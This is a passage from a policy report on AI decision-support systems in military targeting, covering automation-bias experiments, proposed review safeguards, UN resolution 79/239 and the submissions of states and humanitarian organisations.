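Evidence from serving personnel is scarce. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested active-duty US personnel with formal training in searching sonar scans of the seabed for threats. They analysed data from 36 people who had stayed awake for more than 24 hours. Software highlighted possible threats, but it missed some threats and flagged harmless objects. The participants did one session without the software while they were alert, and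 three with it as they grew more tired.

Participants' detection accuracy with the software held steady throughout, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they came to trust the software less. In this job, operators report their confidence, and others use it to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat, so an error in confidence can have consequences even if the detection rate has not changed. Nobody worked without the software while tired, so it is impossible to tell whether the software kept accuracy up or whether these trained people would have stayed as accurate without it.

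Smith and colleagues also review earlier research on why people reject machine advice. In one experiment, operators responded less to alerts from a system that raised many false alarms. In another, they lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the hard ones. A similar loss of trust may plausibly explain why special operators in Somalia disconnected Project Maven's early software. People probably stop trusting a system that mistakes clouds for school buses much sooner than one whose mistakes look reasonable, although reasonable-looking mistakes are harder to catch.

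*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an adviser could influence soldiers' moral priorities. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command post, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet was then given five options in an imaginary war, ranging from the death of all six million soldiers and no civilians to the death of all four million civilians and no soldiers.

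The assistant first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant choosing the option that killed every civilian. After this advice, 49% of the cadets with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their choice. The assistant then recommended keeping civilian deaths low, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. About a third of all cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, and only one protected them less.

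The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from thinking the question over. The two recommendations also always came in the same order. At each stage, no more than 8% of the cadets said they were just doing what the assistant told them. Most gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to bear the risk. If an investigator asks officers after a strike whether they relied on the software, they may answer honestly without recognising its influence.

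### What the tasks leave out

The four set-ups differ in what people knew about the advice and what they could compare it with.

| Experiment | Quality of the advice | What people knew about its quality | What they could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft task (Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues) | Right or wrong at random | Whether the adviser was extensively tested or still undergoing testing | A guide to the aircraft's features, which settled the answer only in the easier rounds |
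| Drone strikes (Holbrook and colleagues) | Random | The robot said that it could be wrong | Their memory |
| Sonar search (Smith and colleagues) | Good but imperfect | What they noticed while using it | The sonar scan |
| Soldiers and civilians (Tossell and colleagues) | No agreed right answer | Three months' experience of the adviser | Their own values |

The 18% from the aircraft task is not directly comparable with the 58% and 67% from the drone task. The 18% covers all rounds with wrong advice, including those in which people had already chosen the wrong answer, while the other two figures cover only cases in which the participant and the machine disagreed. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however, and participants in the drone task could no longer see the evidence. An analyst who receives a score built from phone records is probably in a position more like theirs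 than like that of a cadet with a guide.

Participants' decisions in these experiments could not kill anyone or lead to a court martial. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, or make them keener to share the responsibility with a machine. The experiments also had no commander demanding more targets, as reportedly happened in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures requiring staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves can do harm even when the individual operator is not biased, and they suggest testing this with teams. They would also like to repeat their experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may behave differently from 22-year-old cadets.

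In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a working system might be wrong in one nomination in ten, or fewer. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to stop searching too early when what they are looking for is rare. If that also applies to rare mistakes in a list of targets, a real headquarters would catch a smaller share of them than laboratory results suggest.

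### What a reviewer lets through

An invented example illustrates the effect of careless review. A system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. Two reviewers check them, one carefully and the other quickly.

| | Careful reviewer | Cursory reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Right nominations rejected | 45 of 900 (5%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
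| Total approved | 905 | 981 |
| Wrong nominations among those approved | 50 (5.5%) | 90 (9.2%) |

The careful reviewer keeps 40 more wrong targets off the list, but also leaves out 36 more valid ones. Commanders will notice the missing valid targets sooner, because the armed group goes on using them.

In both cases, 47% of the rejections are mistakes (45 of 95, and 9 of 19). A superior who examined only the rejected nominations would therefore conclude that the two reviewers were equally good. To tell them apart, someone has to investigate a sample of the approvals, which takes longer and may reveal strikes on the wrong people.

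More nominations can also cancel out the benefit of careful review. If the system in the example nominated 2,000 targets of the same quality, the careful reviewer would let through 100 wrong nominations even while keeping up the same standard. That is more than the cursory reviewer let through from the first 1,000.

### Testing the safeguards

Training has the most evidence behind it, though not much. It helped in Skitka's experiment, but only against errors of commission. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military education, but the study did not assign cadets to receive that education or go without it. The nine-country curve also suggests a risk in short courses. If people with a little knowledge rely on AI more than complete beginners do, a short course might increase reliance before further study reduces it.

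The content of the training also matters. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues view the cadets' response favourably, and in service it would usually be sensible. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who have learned to rely on tested systems depend on others to ensure that the tests were honest and covered the conditions in which the officers are now working.

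Wood and Rebera want armed forces to train practical judgement and good character, which they think cannot be reduced to rules or numbers. They may be right, but the effects of such training should still be measurable. If it works, trained officers should reject more wrong target nominations than untrained ones. Professional expertise alone may not be enough to catch a machine's errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

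A second proposal would require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments did this, and many still deferred to the machine. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so participants might have done even worse without this step. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think analytically reduced over-trust. They suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, but neither they nor anyone they cite has tested either measure on decisions about force. Even if the rule changed few decisions, it would leave a record of every case in which a reviewer disagreed with the software and then deferred to it.

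The timing of a person's judgement may be crucial. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 21 pictures labelled by a simulated AI to 192 people, 43 of them students at a graduate school for military officers. Participants did not know that the AI was right only 48% of the time. Some had to say whether they agreed with each label, while others only acknowledged it. Those who had to agree or disagree were consistently more willing to let the AI handle such pictures in future. Asking operators to tick a box marked "I concur" might therefore strengthen their trust in the system they are meant to check. The study measured stated willingness, not errors, and its participants judged after seeing the AI's answer, so it does not count against having people judge before they see it.

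Judging first also assumes that the person still has an independent view. According to *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took it away. The task was not military, but if analysts pick up a targeting system's biases in the same way, their judgement may partly reflect those biases even before they see its advice.

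Minimum review times have some indirect support, since people in the missile-planning study from Cummings's laboratory relied more on the automation when they were short of time. Humr and Canan made people wait between 5 and 35 seconds before rating their willingness to delegate, but did not measure whether longer waits led to better decisions. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time for their first answer and still deferred to the machine's advice, because extra time could not help them recall the symbol they had forgotten. A ten-minute minimum would do little for an analyst who sees only the score.

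None of these experiments tested seeded false targets, which are nominations that supervisors know to be wrong and secretly add to the list. Seeding would at least measure how often a reviewer rejects wrong nominations, which the approval rate cannot. With 20 seeded targets, the careful reviewer in the example would on average reject ten and the cursory one two, a difference that chance would rarely hide. It is unknown whether seeding would also make reviewers more attentive. The seeded targets would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, since obvious fakes would make every reviewer look good, and someone would have to remove them reliably before a strike.

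A second reviewer did not help in Skitka's experiment, though that person was busy with other work. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two judge independently. If they do, two careful reviewers would let through 25 of the 100 wrong nominations, compared with 50 for one careful reviewer. Two cursory reviewers judging independently would let through 81, and probably closer to 90 if the second could see that the first had approved the target.

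## The first UN resolution and the states' submissions, 2024–2025

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, but the General Assembly did not take up military AI as a whole until 2024. By then Project Maven was seven years old, and journalists had been reporting on the Gospel for about a year. In early 2025 the Secretary-General asked states for their views. He published the 31 replies that arrived in time, with a summary and his own conclusions, in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025, A/80/78). Nine of the 31 states mentioned decision support by name, and only four mentioned automation bias.

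### Why the UN debate left out decision support

For most of that decade, states held the discussion in Geneva, in the CCW expert group, whose mandate does not cover AI-DSS. How states saw the danger probably mattered as much as the mandate. They worried about weapons that no human controlled, and their usual remedy was to keep a human in charge. A commander who approves targets from a ranked list already seems to meet that requirement, even when spending 20 seconds on each target.

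States still disagree about how narrow the Geneva group is. Russia told the Secretary-General that the group's discussions go well beyond autonomous weapons and called it the best forum for military AI. China did submit a paper to the CCW in 2021 on military uses of AI in general. Egypt disagrees with Russia, arguing that the group has no mandate for such a varied subject and that not every state belongs to the CCW. The group's current task supports Egypt's view, since Italy and Pakistan both describe it as developing elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. El Salvador noted that states had mainly debated AI in the context of autonomous weapons, while armed forces were already using it in decisions about "who or what to attack".

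### From The Hague to resolution 79/239

The wider discussion began outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discussed military AI of every kind. The Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a Call to Action.

In the same year the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Lithuania, which joined that November, describes the declaration's principles as non-binding. According to Italy, states that endorse the declaration commit to minimising unintended bias, testing their systems rigorously and building in safeguards against unintended consequences. Austria and Germany lead the declaration's working group on oversight.

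Supporters of REAIM then tried to bring in more countries by holding regional meetings in Chile, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Türkiye in 2024. The Chile meeting brought together 12 Latin American and Caribbean states. South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The summit produced a Blueprint for Action, which Italy summarises as principles on international law, human responsibility, reliable systems and appropriate human involvement. The Blueprint also calls on states to develop effective legal reviews.

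Five weeks after the Seoul summit, 22 states submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee. The draft published by the United Nations General Assembly lists the original sponsors as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Kenya, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five hosts of the regional meetings were among them, so the meetings seem to have helped win support for the resolution. China, India, Israel and Russia were not original sponsors.

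The United Nations General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). Israel and Peru report voting in favour, so the Assembly did not adopt it by consensus. The published text does not include the vote count. The Assembly passed the nine operative paragraphs, which contain its decisions and requests, as the sponsors had drafted them.

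In the resolution, the Assembly affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It encourages states to assess the risks and benefits, hold talks inside and outside the UN, and share knowledge with developing countries, but does not oblige them to change or disclose any system. It asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to list proposed rules and principles. It also asks him to invite views from the Red Cross, civil society, researchers and industry, which the next section covers.

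The focus on areas other than autonomous weapons put AI-DSS on the UN's agenda and avoided competition with the talks in Geneva. The resolution did not define AI. It covered every stage of a system's life, from before design to decommissioning, and included "systems that support military operations" as well as weapons. AI-DSS clearly belong among those systems, although the resolution did not name them. It excluded civilian AI, but the line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw when armed forces buy much of their software from companies that also sell to civilians.

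The Assembly refers to human judgement and control over the use of force only once, in the resolution's preamble, as one of the safeguards states need. The operative paragraphs do not mention targeting or the people who use these systems.

### Who replied and who did not

The UN's disarmament office wrote to all member states on 12 February 2025. The United Nations report contains the replies that arrived by 11 April, plus one from the European Union:

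- Europe (15): Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Serbia, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- Asia and the Middle East (9): China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea
- Latin America (5): Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru
- Africa (1): Egypt
- Oceania (1): New Zealand

These states make up 16% of the UN's members, and nearly half are European. No government in sub-Saharan Africa replied in time, and neither did Australia, North Korea or Saudi Arabia.

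The United States was the most important absentee and the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not reply by the deadline. It had sponsored the resolution and led the Political Declaration, and its armed forces run the best-documented targeting system of this kind. A later section covers the change in its vote in 2025. Ten other original sponsors, including Brazil, Canada, Kenya and Türkiye, also did not reply in time, so half of the states that proposed the consultation were missing from it. They may have replied later, since UNODA keeps late submissions in its online library.

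In his summary, the Secretary-General does not identify which of the 31 states holds which view. He writes that "several States" made a point or that "the view was expressed", which could mean one government or many. Readers can get a more exact count from the replies themselves.

### Which states described the problem

The table shows how many of the 31 states wrote about the subjects that matter most for target nomination. It leaves out states that only list "explainability" or "transparency" among their principles without describing opacity as a risk.

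| Subject | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support, by name | Austria, Greece (only for nuclear weapons), Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, Peru, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland | 9 |
| Automation bias, by name | Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, South Korea | 4 |
| Excessive trust in AI, in other words | Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 3 |
| Opacity as a risk | Austria, Egypt, France, Greece, Norway, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 10 |

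Norway, Pakistan and South Korea are the only states whose submissions explicitly cover decision support, automation bias and opacity. Norway wants particular attention given to systems that support combat, including decision support, because losing human control over them can do especially serious harm. Pakistan warns that commanders may accept a flawed recommendation without regard for context or caution. It adds that they might later blame the software, which would complicate a war crimes investigation.

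South Korea gives more weight to the benefits. It expects decision support to help armed forces tell combatants from civilians and estimate the harm an attack would do. It also wants personnel to be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what the software produces. Requiring trust in general is questionable, since participants in Holbrook's drone experiment trusted random advice. Users need to trust correct outputs and doubt wrong ones, which is much harder to achieve than general trust.

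Switzerland's reply describes the dilemma most clearly, though it does not use the term "automation bias". In a fast-moving crisis, a decision-support tool might recommend aggressive action without an explanation. Commanders could then "blindly follow flawed guidance or waste critical time questioning it". The United Kingdom likewise warns that operators could trust outputs too much without understanding the assumptions behind them.

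Switzerland also warns, more precisely than any other state, that developers could build a permissive reading of the law into a system or its training data, for example by broadening the definition of a lawful target or raising the limit on civilian harm. The software would then apply that reading on a large scale. Switzerland names no country, but the reported inclusion of civil defence workers in Lavender's training examples would fit the description.

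The Netherlands treats automation bias mainly as an accountability problem, because the bias makes it harder to establish who was responsible for a decision based on a bad output. It also concedes that AI could make conflicts more intense and lethal, since it can identify possible targets faster and in greater numbers than people can.

The Secretary-General's summary lists automation bias "resulting from insufficiently trained human operators", but none of the four states that name this bias says poor training causes it. South Korea comes closest, but it mentions over-reliance and insufficient training as separate possibilities. The summary therefore makes training look like the obvious solution, although training had only a limited effect in Skitka's experiments.

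Other states describe support systems without mentioning that users might trust them too much. France cites its Oreille d'or (golden ear) system, which sorts through large amounts of acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the useful signals. This could save a great deal of work, but an operator may never hear a signal that the software has wrongly discarded, which is an error of omission. France discusses biased and opaque results elsewhere in its reply but does not connect them with this system.

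Russia recommends using AI to gather and process information for military decisions as one way to reduce the risks of AI weapons. That makes sense if the main danger is a machine that fires by itself, but it does not protect against a headquarters approving wrong targets because the software proposed them.

Israel says that AI may help armed forces comply with IHL, asks states not to stigmatise the technology and lists general principles such as accountability and appropriate care. It does not mention targeting or decision support, so its reply adds nothing to the dispute over how its forces used Lavender and the Gospel. Ukraine, which was using AI in a war at the time, says somewhat more about the dangers. It warns against hastily introducing systems that are poor at identifying targets, but gives no details of its own.

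No state cites an experiment on excessive trust or gives an error rate for a system it uses. Many expect AI to make operations more precise and reduce human error, but they offer no figures for that either.

### What the human has to do

Almost all the states want humans to remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about what this requires. The table compares ten positions in the United Nations report, from opposing new rules to supporting a treaty.

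| State | Human role | New rules | Where to hold talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Human control over weapons; humans bear ultimate responsibility | Guidelines, national laws and testing | UN, with all states taking part |
| Egypt | Human judgement, intervention, oversight and control | Treaty on autonomous weapons; common understanding on other uses first | One new UN process |
| El Salvador | AI may inform human decisions but never replace them | Norms first, binding instruments later | No forum named |
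| India | Human judgement and oversight | Appropriate regulation of uses, not of the technology | No forum named |
| Iran | None specified | Binding agreement, with AI for peaceful purposes only | UN, by consensus |
| Netherlands | Judgement and control that suit the context | Flexible safeguards that leave room for innovation | Global dialogue that includes industry and civil society |
| Pakistan | Human control, especially over nuclear weapons | Treaty on autonomous weapons; guidelines for military AI | Several existing UN bodies |
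| Russia | Human responsibility; each state chooses the form of control | None for now | CCW group and Disarmament Commission |
| South Korea | Appropriate human involvement | Principles and national measures; a treaty would be premature | UN alongside REAIM |
| Switzerland | Judgement and control that suit the context | Shared principles; study whether more is necessary | Regular UN process |

The best-known phrase in this debate is "meaningful human control". Indonesia, Mexico, Norway and Peru use it for military AI in general, while New Zealand and Pakistan use it only for nuclear weapons. Argentina and El Salvador replied in Spanish, and the English versions ask for "significant human control", which is probably a translation of the same phrase. Indonesia supports the idea but notes that states have not yet agreed on what "meaningful" entails.

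The Netherlands and Switzerland prefer "context-appropriate" control and judgement, and the United Kingdom refers to context-appropriate involvement. The Netherlands argues in its reply that more human control does not ensure more responsible AI and that states must decide the right amount case by case. The experiments offer some support for this. In Skitka's study, a second person at the screen did not reduce errors, and in Humr and Canan's, requiring a click on "agree" may have increased trust. But the Dutch position sets no minimum, so a state could decide after a strike that 20 seconds of review had been appropriate.

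Russia rejects both phrases because they have no basis in law and, in its view, politicise the discussion. It accepts that humans are responsible for decisions to use force, but says that control need not be direct and that a state could exercise it by limiting the types of target, the area or the length of an operation. Russia would also let either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" intervene to change what a weapon is doing. If that system can be a machine, the requirement does not guarantee that a person will notice a mistake.

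Russia also lists operators' "moral, religious or ethical beliefs" among the sources of harm that AI could reduce. The Israeli officer B. similarly said that he trusted a statistical method more than a grieving soldier. Pakistan instead fears that leaving such decisions to machines would diminish compassion and moral reasoning. Both states could be right about different people. The same belief may lead one officer to strike in anger and another to refuse an unlawful order, and software that removes its influence would prevent both.

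China wants relevant weapons systems to be under human control. On a narrow reading, this would not cover software that only advises, because a human still operates the weapon. China's other principle, that humans bear ultimate responsibility, applies more widely but does not specify what the responsible person has to check. India calls human judgement and oversight essential, but neither is among the five principles of the framework it is developing to evaluate military AI: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

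A few states say more about the user's own thinking. France requires that an operator or commander be able to judge independently whether the system's results comply with their orders and the law. Switzerland wants AI to leave people their "cognitive autonomy" in decisions. Egypt asks for critical human review of all the software and algorithms involved. France's requirement is probably the easiest to test, because an inspector could give officers some wrong results and see whether they noticed. No state proposes such a test, a minimum review time, or a requirement that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

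### Existing law, treaties and national measures

Most states accept that existing international law applies to military AI. Iran is the exception and calls it premature to assert that international humanitarian law and human rights law apply in full, because the law may need to adapt. It wants a binding agreement instead of voluntary norms. Until such an agreement exists, Iran's position would leave the legal duties of anyone who uses an AI decision support system less certain than other states consider them to be.

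Russia sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions or changes to the law, and thinks it is too early even for voluntary rules of conduct. South Korea considers a binding instrument premature because states do not yet share an understanding of responsible military AI, but it supports norms and national measures in the meantime. Argentina warns against general or premature regulation that could hold back legitimate defensive technology.

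Russia, Iran and Mexico objected for different reasons to the word "responsible", which is central to both REAIM and the resolution. Russia regards it as a Western concept with no basis in international law. Iran calls it too abstract and wants to replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application". Mexico is concerned that states might take the term as tacit approval of autonomous AI weapons, so it insists on linking responsibility to legality and accountability.

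Many of the treaty supporters (Austria, Egypt, Italy, Mexico and Pakistan) want binding rules on autonomous weapons. When a person approves each strike, such rules would cover AI-DSS such as Maven or Lavender only if the negotiators also set a standard for that approval. Only El Salvador, Iran and Serbia clearly want binding rules for military AI more generally. Indonesia calls for "legal and regulatory" frameworks, which might mean the same thing.

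Of these states, El Salvador gives targeting the most attention. It sees benefits mainly in uses unrelated to identifying targets or using force, such as administrative data analysis. It would regulate or prohibit AI functions that limit human control over force, and those that reproduce biases from unrepresentative or historical data. Because technology moves faster than treaty law, El Salvador would start with norms of responsible behaviour and build binding commitments on them. This approach would make a tool like Lavender an obvious candidate for regulation, even though it does not fire weapons.

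Several national measures in the replies would address weaknesses that earlier cases exposed:

- Spain says that testers should assess an AI system in a different setting from the one in which it was trained. This could reveal a drop in accuracy like the one in the Philippines before anyone relied on the results.
- Switzerland wants version control, new validation and formal approval whenever someone modifies a system. Maven's overnight retraining for Ukraine would have been hard to reconcile with this.
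- Norway wants operators to know how their system normally behaves, so that they can recognise when something is wrong.
- France would repeat the legal review of a weapon system when new components may significantly change its effects.
- Israel suggests legal reviews of "military AI capabilities", and Indonesia wants reviews at all stages from procurement to evaluation. Both descriptions are broad enough to include AI-DSS, whose status under Article 36 is unclear.

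These measures depend on each state checking its own forces. Pakistan offers the most concrete proposal for openness between states. It wants the Secretary-General to report regularly on military AI capabilities, using information that states provide voluntarily, and suggests that the UN might eventually keep a register of military applications. Egypt, by contrast, wants to avoid "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms".

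### Who should host the talks

The choice of forum affects which states can block a decision and whether anyone discusses decision support. Russia wants to keep the subject in the CCW group and the Disarmament Commission, a UN body that makes recommendations. Under the CCW's consensus rule, Russia could block any conclusion it disliked. Russia describes the REAIM summits as divisive and says their results cannot serve as a basis for further work.

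Egypt proposes the most far-reaching alternative, a single UN process open to every state. Apart from autonomous weapons, it would give priority to command and control and to target selection, ahead of logistics and intelligence. The emphasis on target selection is welcome, but Maven's development showed that target selection is hard to separate from intelligence, since most of what an AI-DSS contributes to a target folder is intelligence.

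Singapore would welcome an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Switzerland wants a regular UN process that includes scientists and industry. France suggests the First Committee and a single framework, though it also wants rules that can win consensus and the active participation of the states that develop these systems. Pakistan would rather use several existing bodies for now, each for a different part of the problem. Iran accepts only a UN process that works by consensus.

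Germany, Japan and South Korea value the work outside the UN and want it to continue. Germany considers the existing processes an excellent framework. The UN can complement them by including states that stayed away from the summits in The Hague and Seoul, but it also gives a voice to governments that reject the summits' language.

### What the Secretary-General concluded

The Secretary-General went further than most states on procedure. In the United Nations report, he recommends that states take "concrete steps" towards a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI during the session that opened in September 2025. Egypt, France, Serbia, Singapore and Switzerland had asked for something similar. Russia firmly opposed a new forum. Many others had only called for dialogue or had not said where it should take place.

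The Secretary-General was also more willing than the states to mention current wars. No state mentioned Gaza in its reply, and India referred only in general terms to the lessons of ongoing conflicts. He wrote that reported uses of AI in "present-day conflicts" raised concerns about human control and about AI's role in hostilities in densely populated areas. He did not name a country or a system, but the description fits the reports from Gaza.

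He also went beyond the Assembly's resolution, which had excluded civilian AI. He called the possible integration of civilian AI into the military domain a growing concern and urged states to examine where the two overlap. He described the Assembly's statement that international law applies as an important baseline, and added that important questions about how it applies remain open. That is more cautious than Russia's view that the existing rules are sufficient.

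He proposed less on decision support than some of the states did. His strongest language concerns machines with the power and discretion to take human lives, which he calls "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He is condemning autonomous weapons here, the one area the Assembly had asked states not to focus on. He provides no standard for a system that nominates a target and leaves the final decision to a person. His conclusions do not mention automation bias or set conditions for using AI to nominate targets.

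He also left the states to decide whether the new process would be only for exchanging views or for drafting rules, and whether a single government could block the result.

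## What the Red Cross, campaigners and researchers asked for, 2025

The General Assembly had also invited views from organisations other than governments. Eighteen replied by the deadline of 11 April 2025: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the ICRC, twelve civil society groups, three research bodies and one company, Microsoft. The Secretary-General summarised only the states' replies. UNODA printed the organisations' replies in an annex, but the annex only summarises the ICRC's reply and leaves out its recommendations, which are the most detailed proposals on decision support.

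### From sixteen safeguards to a complete ban

Those proposals are in the full version of the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use an AI-DSS. It thinks careful use could reduce civilian harm, for example if the software alerts troops to civilians nearby or recognises the emblems that mark protected places. In general, it requires that the software must support human judgement and not hinder or replace it. It fears that someone will launch an attack based solely on a machine's output and so become a "human rubber stamp".

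The ICRC turns this condition into 16 preliminary recommendations. These matter most for targeting:

- Other sources: users must check an output against all other information reasonably available, and must not make it the sole basis for a legal assessment.
- Interface: users should be able to challenge an output, and the display should not overwhelm them with information.
- Testing: developers should test how people are likely to use the software, including whether they rely on it too much, in conditions that include civilians and an enemy who tries to deceive. They should record the limits of the tests and tell users about them.
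- Tactical patience: armed forces should consider deliberately slowing down at certain points, to leave time for thought.
- Reviews after use: users should examine both the output and how people responded to it, and there should be a way to suspend a system until someone has fixed it.
- Excluded uses: nobody should build an AI-DSS into nuclear command and control, or feed its target recommendations directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

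Under the last exclusion, the ban does not apply if an officer has to click "approve" before the weapon fires. Civilians would then rely on the other recommendations for protection, and armed forces would have to enforce most of those on themselves.

The ICRC also argues for testing again during a war because training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, as each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Suppose a system treats frequently changing phones as a sign that someone belongs to an armed group. If the fighters find out, they will stop changing phones, and most people who still match the pattern will be civilians.

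Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, mainly campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* argues that a strike with only nominal human approval is not far from a strike by an autonomous weapon. The coalition wants states to adapt many of the rules proposed for those weapons to decision support, and to consider further legal instruments besides the treaty. It wants to prevent "unacceptable" uses of AI-DSS but does not ask for a ban on all such systems. The submission cites the reports of minimal, high-speed approval in Gaza, but does not say how much review would make such a use acceptable.

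The *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* from Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, also starts with Gaza. It complains that outsiders do not know how often operators reject a recommendation or whether they understand how the system reached it. It asks states for norms, regulations and training to counter automation bias, and for export controls on civilian technology that armed forces could adapt.

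Other groups want much stricter limits:

- ICRAC (2025), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of experts that belongs to Stop Killer Robots. It argues that the speed and scale of target generation make human judgement impossible or meaningless. Where AI-enabled targeting is shown to be contrary to international law, it wants no AI in targeting.
- Peace Movement Aotearoa, from New Zealand, wants a treaty that covers software for generating targets as well as autonomous weapons. It would start by prohibiting systems that target human beings.
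- The InterAgency Institute wants red lines against decision-support systems that reproduce the problems of autonomous weapons, such as automation bias and a lower threshold for violence.
- The International Humanitarian Law and Youth Initiative wants states to stop using AI in military activities immediately and to work towards a global ban.

ICRAC's demand is weaker than it appears because it covers targeting that is already illegal, and showing that a particular use broke the law would require the strike files, which the armed forces hold. A complete ban would avoid that difficulty, but it would also prohibit the software that the ICRC hopes will warn troops about civilians.

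The InterAgency Institute notes that people can process data without AI and cause the same problems if nobody examines the results properly, which complicates the case for banning AI as such. An armed force could sort phone records by a few fixed rules, produce an equally bad list of suspects and claim that a ban on AI did not apply. A rule about how people must check a target would apply whether or not the list was made with AI.

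WILPF (2025), a women's peace organisation, stresses that the use of force needs human emotion, analysis and judgement. Russia, by contrast, had listed operators' moral and religious beliefs among the sources of harm that AI could reduce.

### A decision spread over many people

AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, studies how military AI changes what people regard as an acceptable use of force. Its *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* defines human agency as the capacity to understand what a system does and what effects it has in a given situation, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that keeps someone responsible. AutoNorms argues that agency in targeting is distributed across people and software, which form one system and influence each other. The presence of a human at the end of the process therefore does not show how much control that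 person has.

AutoNorms describes distributed agency as a spectrum, on which some arrangements give people more room to decide and others less. Software that gathers every report on a building might widen an officer's view. Software that recommends a single course of action narrows the options, and AutoNorms expects this to make automation bias worse. Distributed agency means that choices someone made earlier reach the officer through data, settings and a screen, and it does not require software to have aims of its own.

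The table applies the idea to an invented strike on a suspected fighter at home.

| Choice | Who makes it | What the approving officer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which people serve as examples of fighters | Developers and intelligence staff, perhaps years earlier | Very little, unless someone kept a record |
| What score is high enough | A commander or a technical team | Ask for stronger evidence, if the officer knows the threshold |
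| Which names appear at the top of the screen | The designer of the interface | Scroll down, but not see names that the software left out |
| How many civilians are in the house | Another program, using phone locations | Ask for a separate check |
| Whether the evidence supports the name | An analyst | Read the file |
| Whether to strike | The approving officer | Refuse |

The claim that one person at the end cannot restore control is too strong for a single strike, since an officer with time and separate evidence can refuse the strike and save a man whom the software has wrongly flagged. The claim is right about the list as a whole, because the next name comes from the same examples and the same threshold, and the officer cannot reconsider a name that never appeared.

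A sceptic could reply that armies have always divided decisions in this way. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for example, the people who kept the databases influenced the result as much as the person who approved the target. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a building is on the list, whereas nobody can explain a threshold that a technician set last year and forgot. Good records would narrow this difference, so the problem is partly administrative and only partly due to AI.

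Distributed agency also makes it easier for everyone to avoid blame. AutoNorms warns that people may feel less morally responsible for decisions that affect other people's lives. In law, a commander answers for the whole decision, but a criminal conviction usually depends on what a particular person knew or intended. If thirty people each contributed a little, perhaps none knew enough to be guilty. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose reply UNODA also printed, asks for institutions as well as individuals to be held accountable, and for victims to receive redress. A family could then receive compensation even if prosecutors couldn't prove a case against any one officer.

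The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023, expects more good from military AI but accepts part of this diagnosis. Its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* says that keeping humans responsible may require attention to decisions made earlier in a system's life, because the system shapes the behaviour of everyone who works with it.

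AutoNorms makes fairly modest requests. It asks the First Committee to put decision support at the centre of its debate on military AI, and states to work with researchers and civil society on guidance and operational standards. It also asks states to map "problematic" practices as well as good ones. Mapping the problematic ones would probably be the most useful step and the hardest to obtain, because armed forces would have to describe their own failures.

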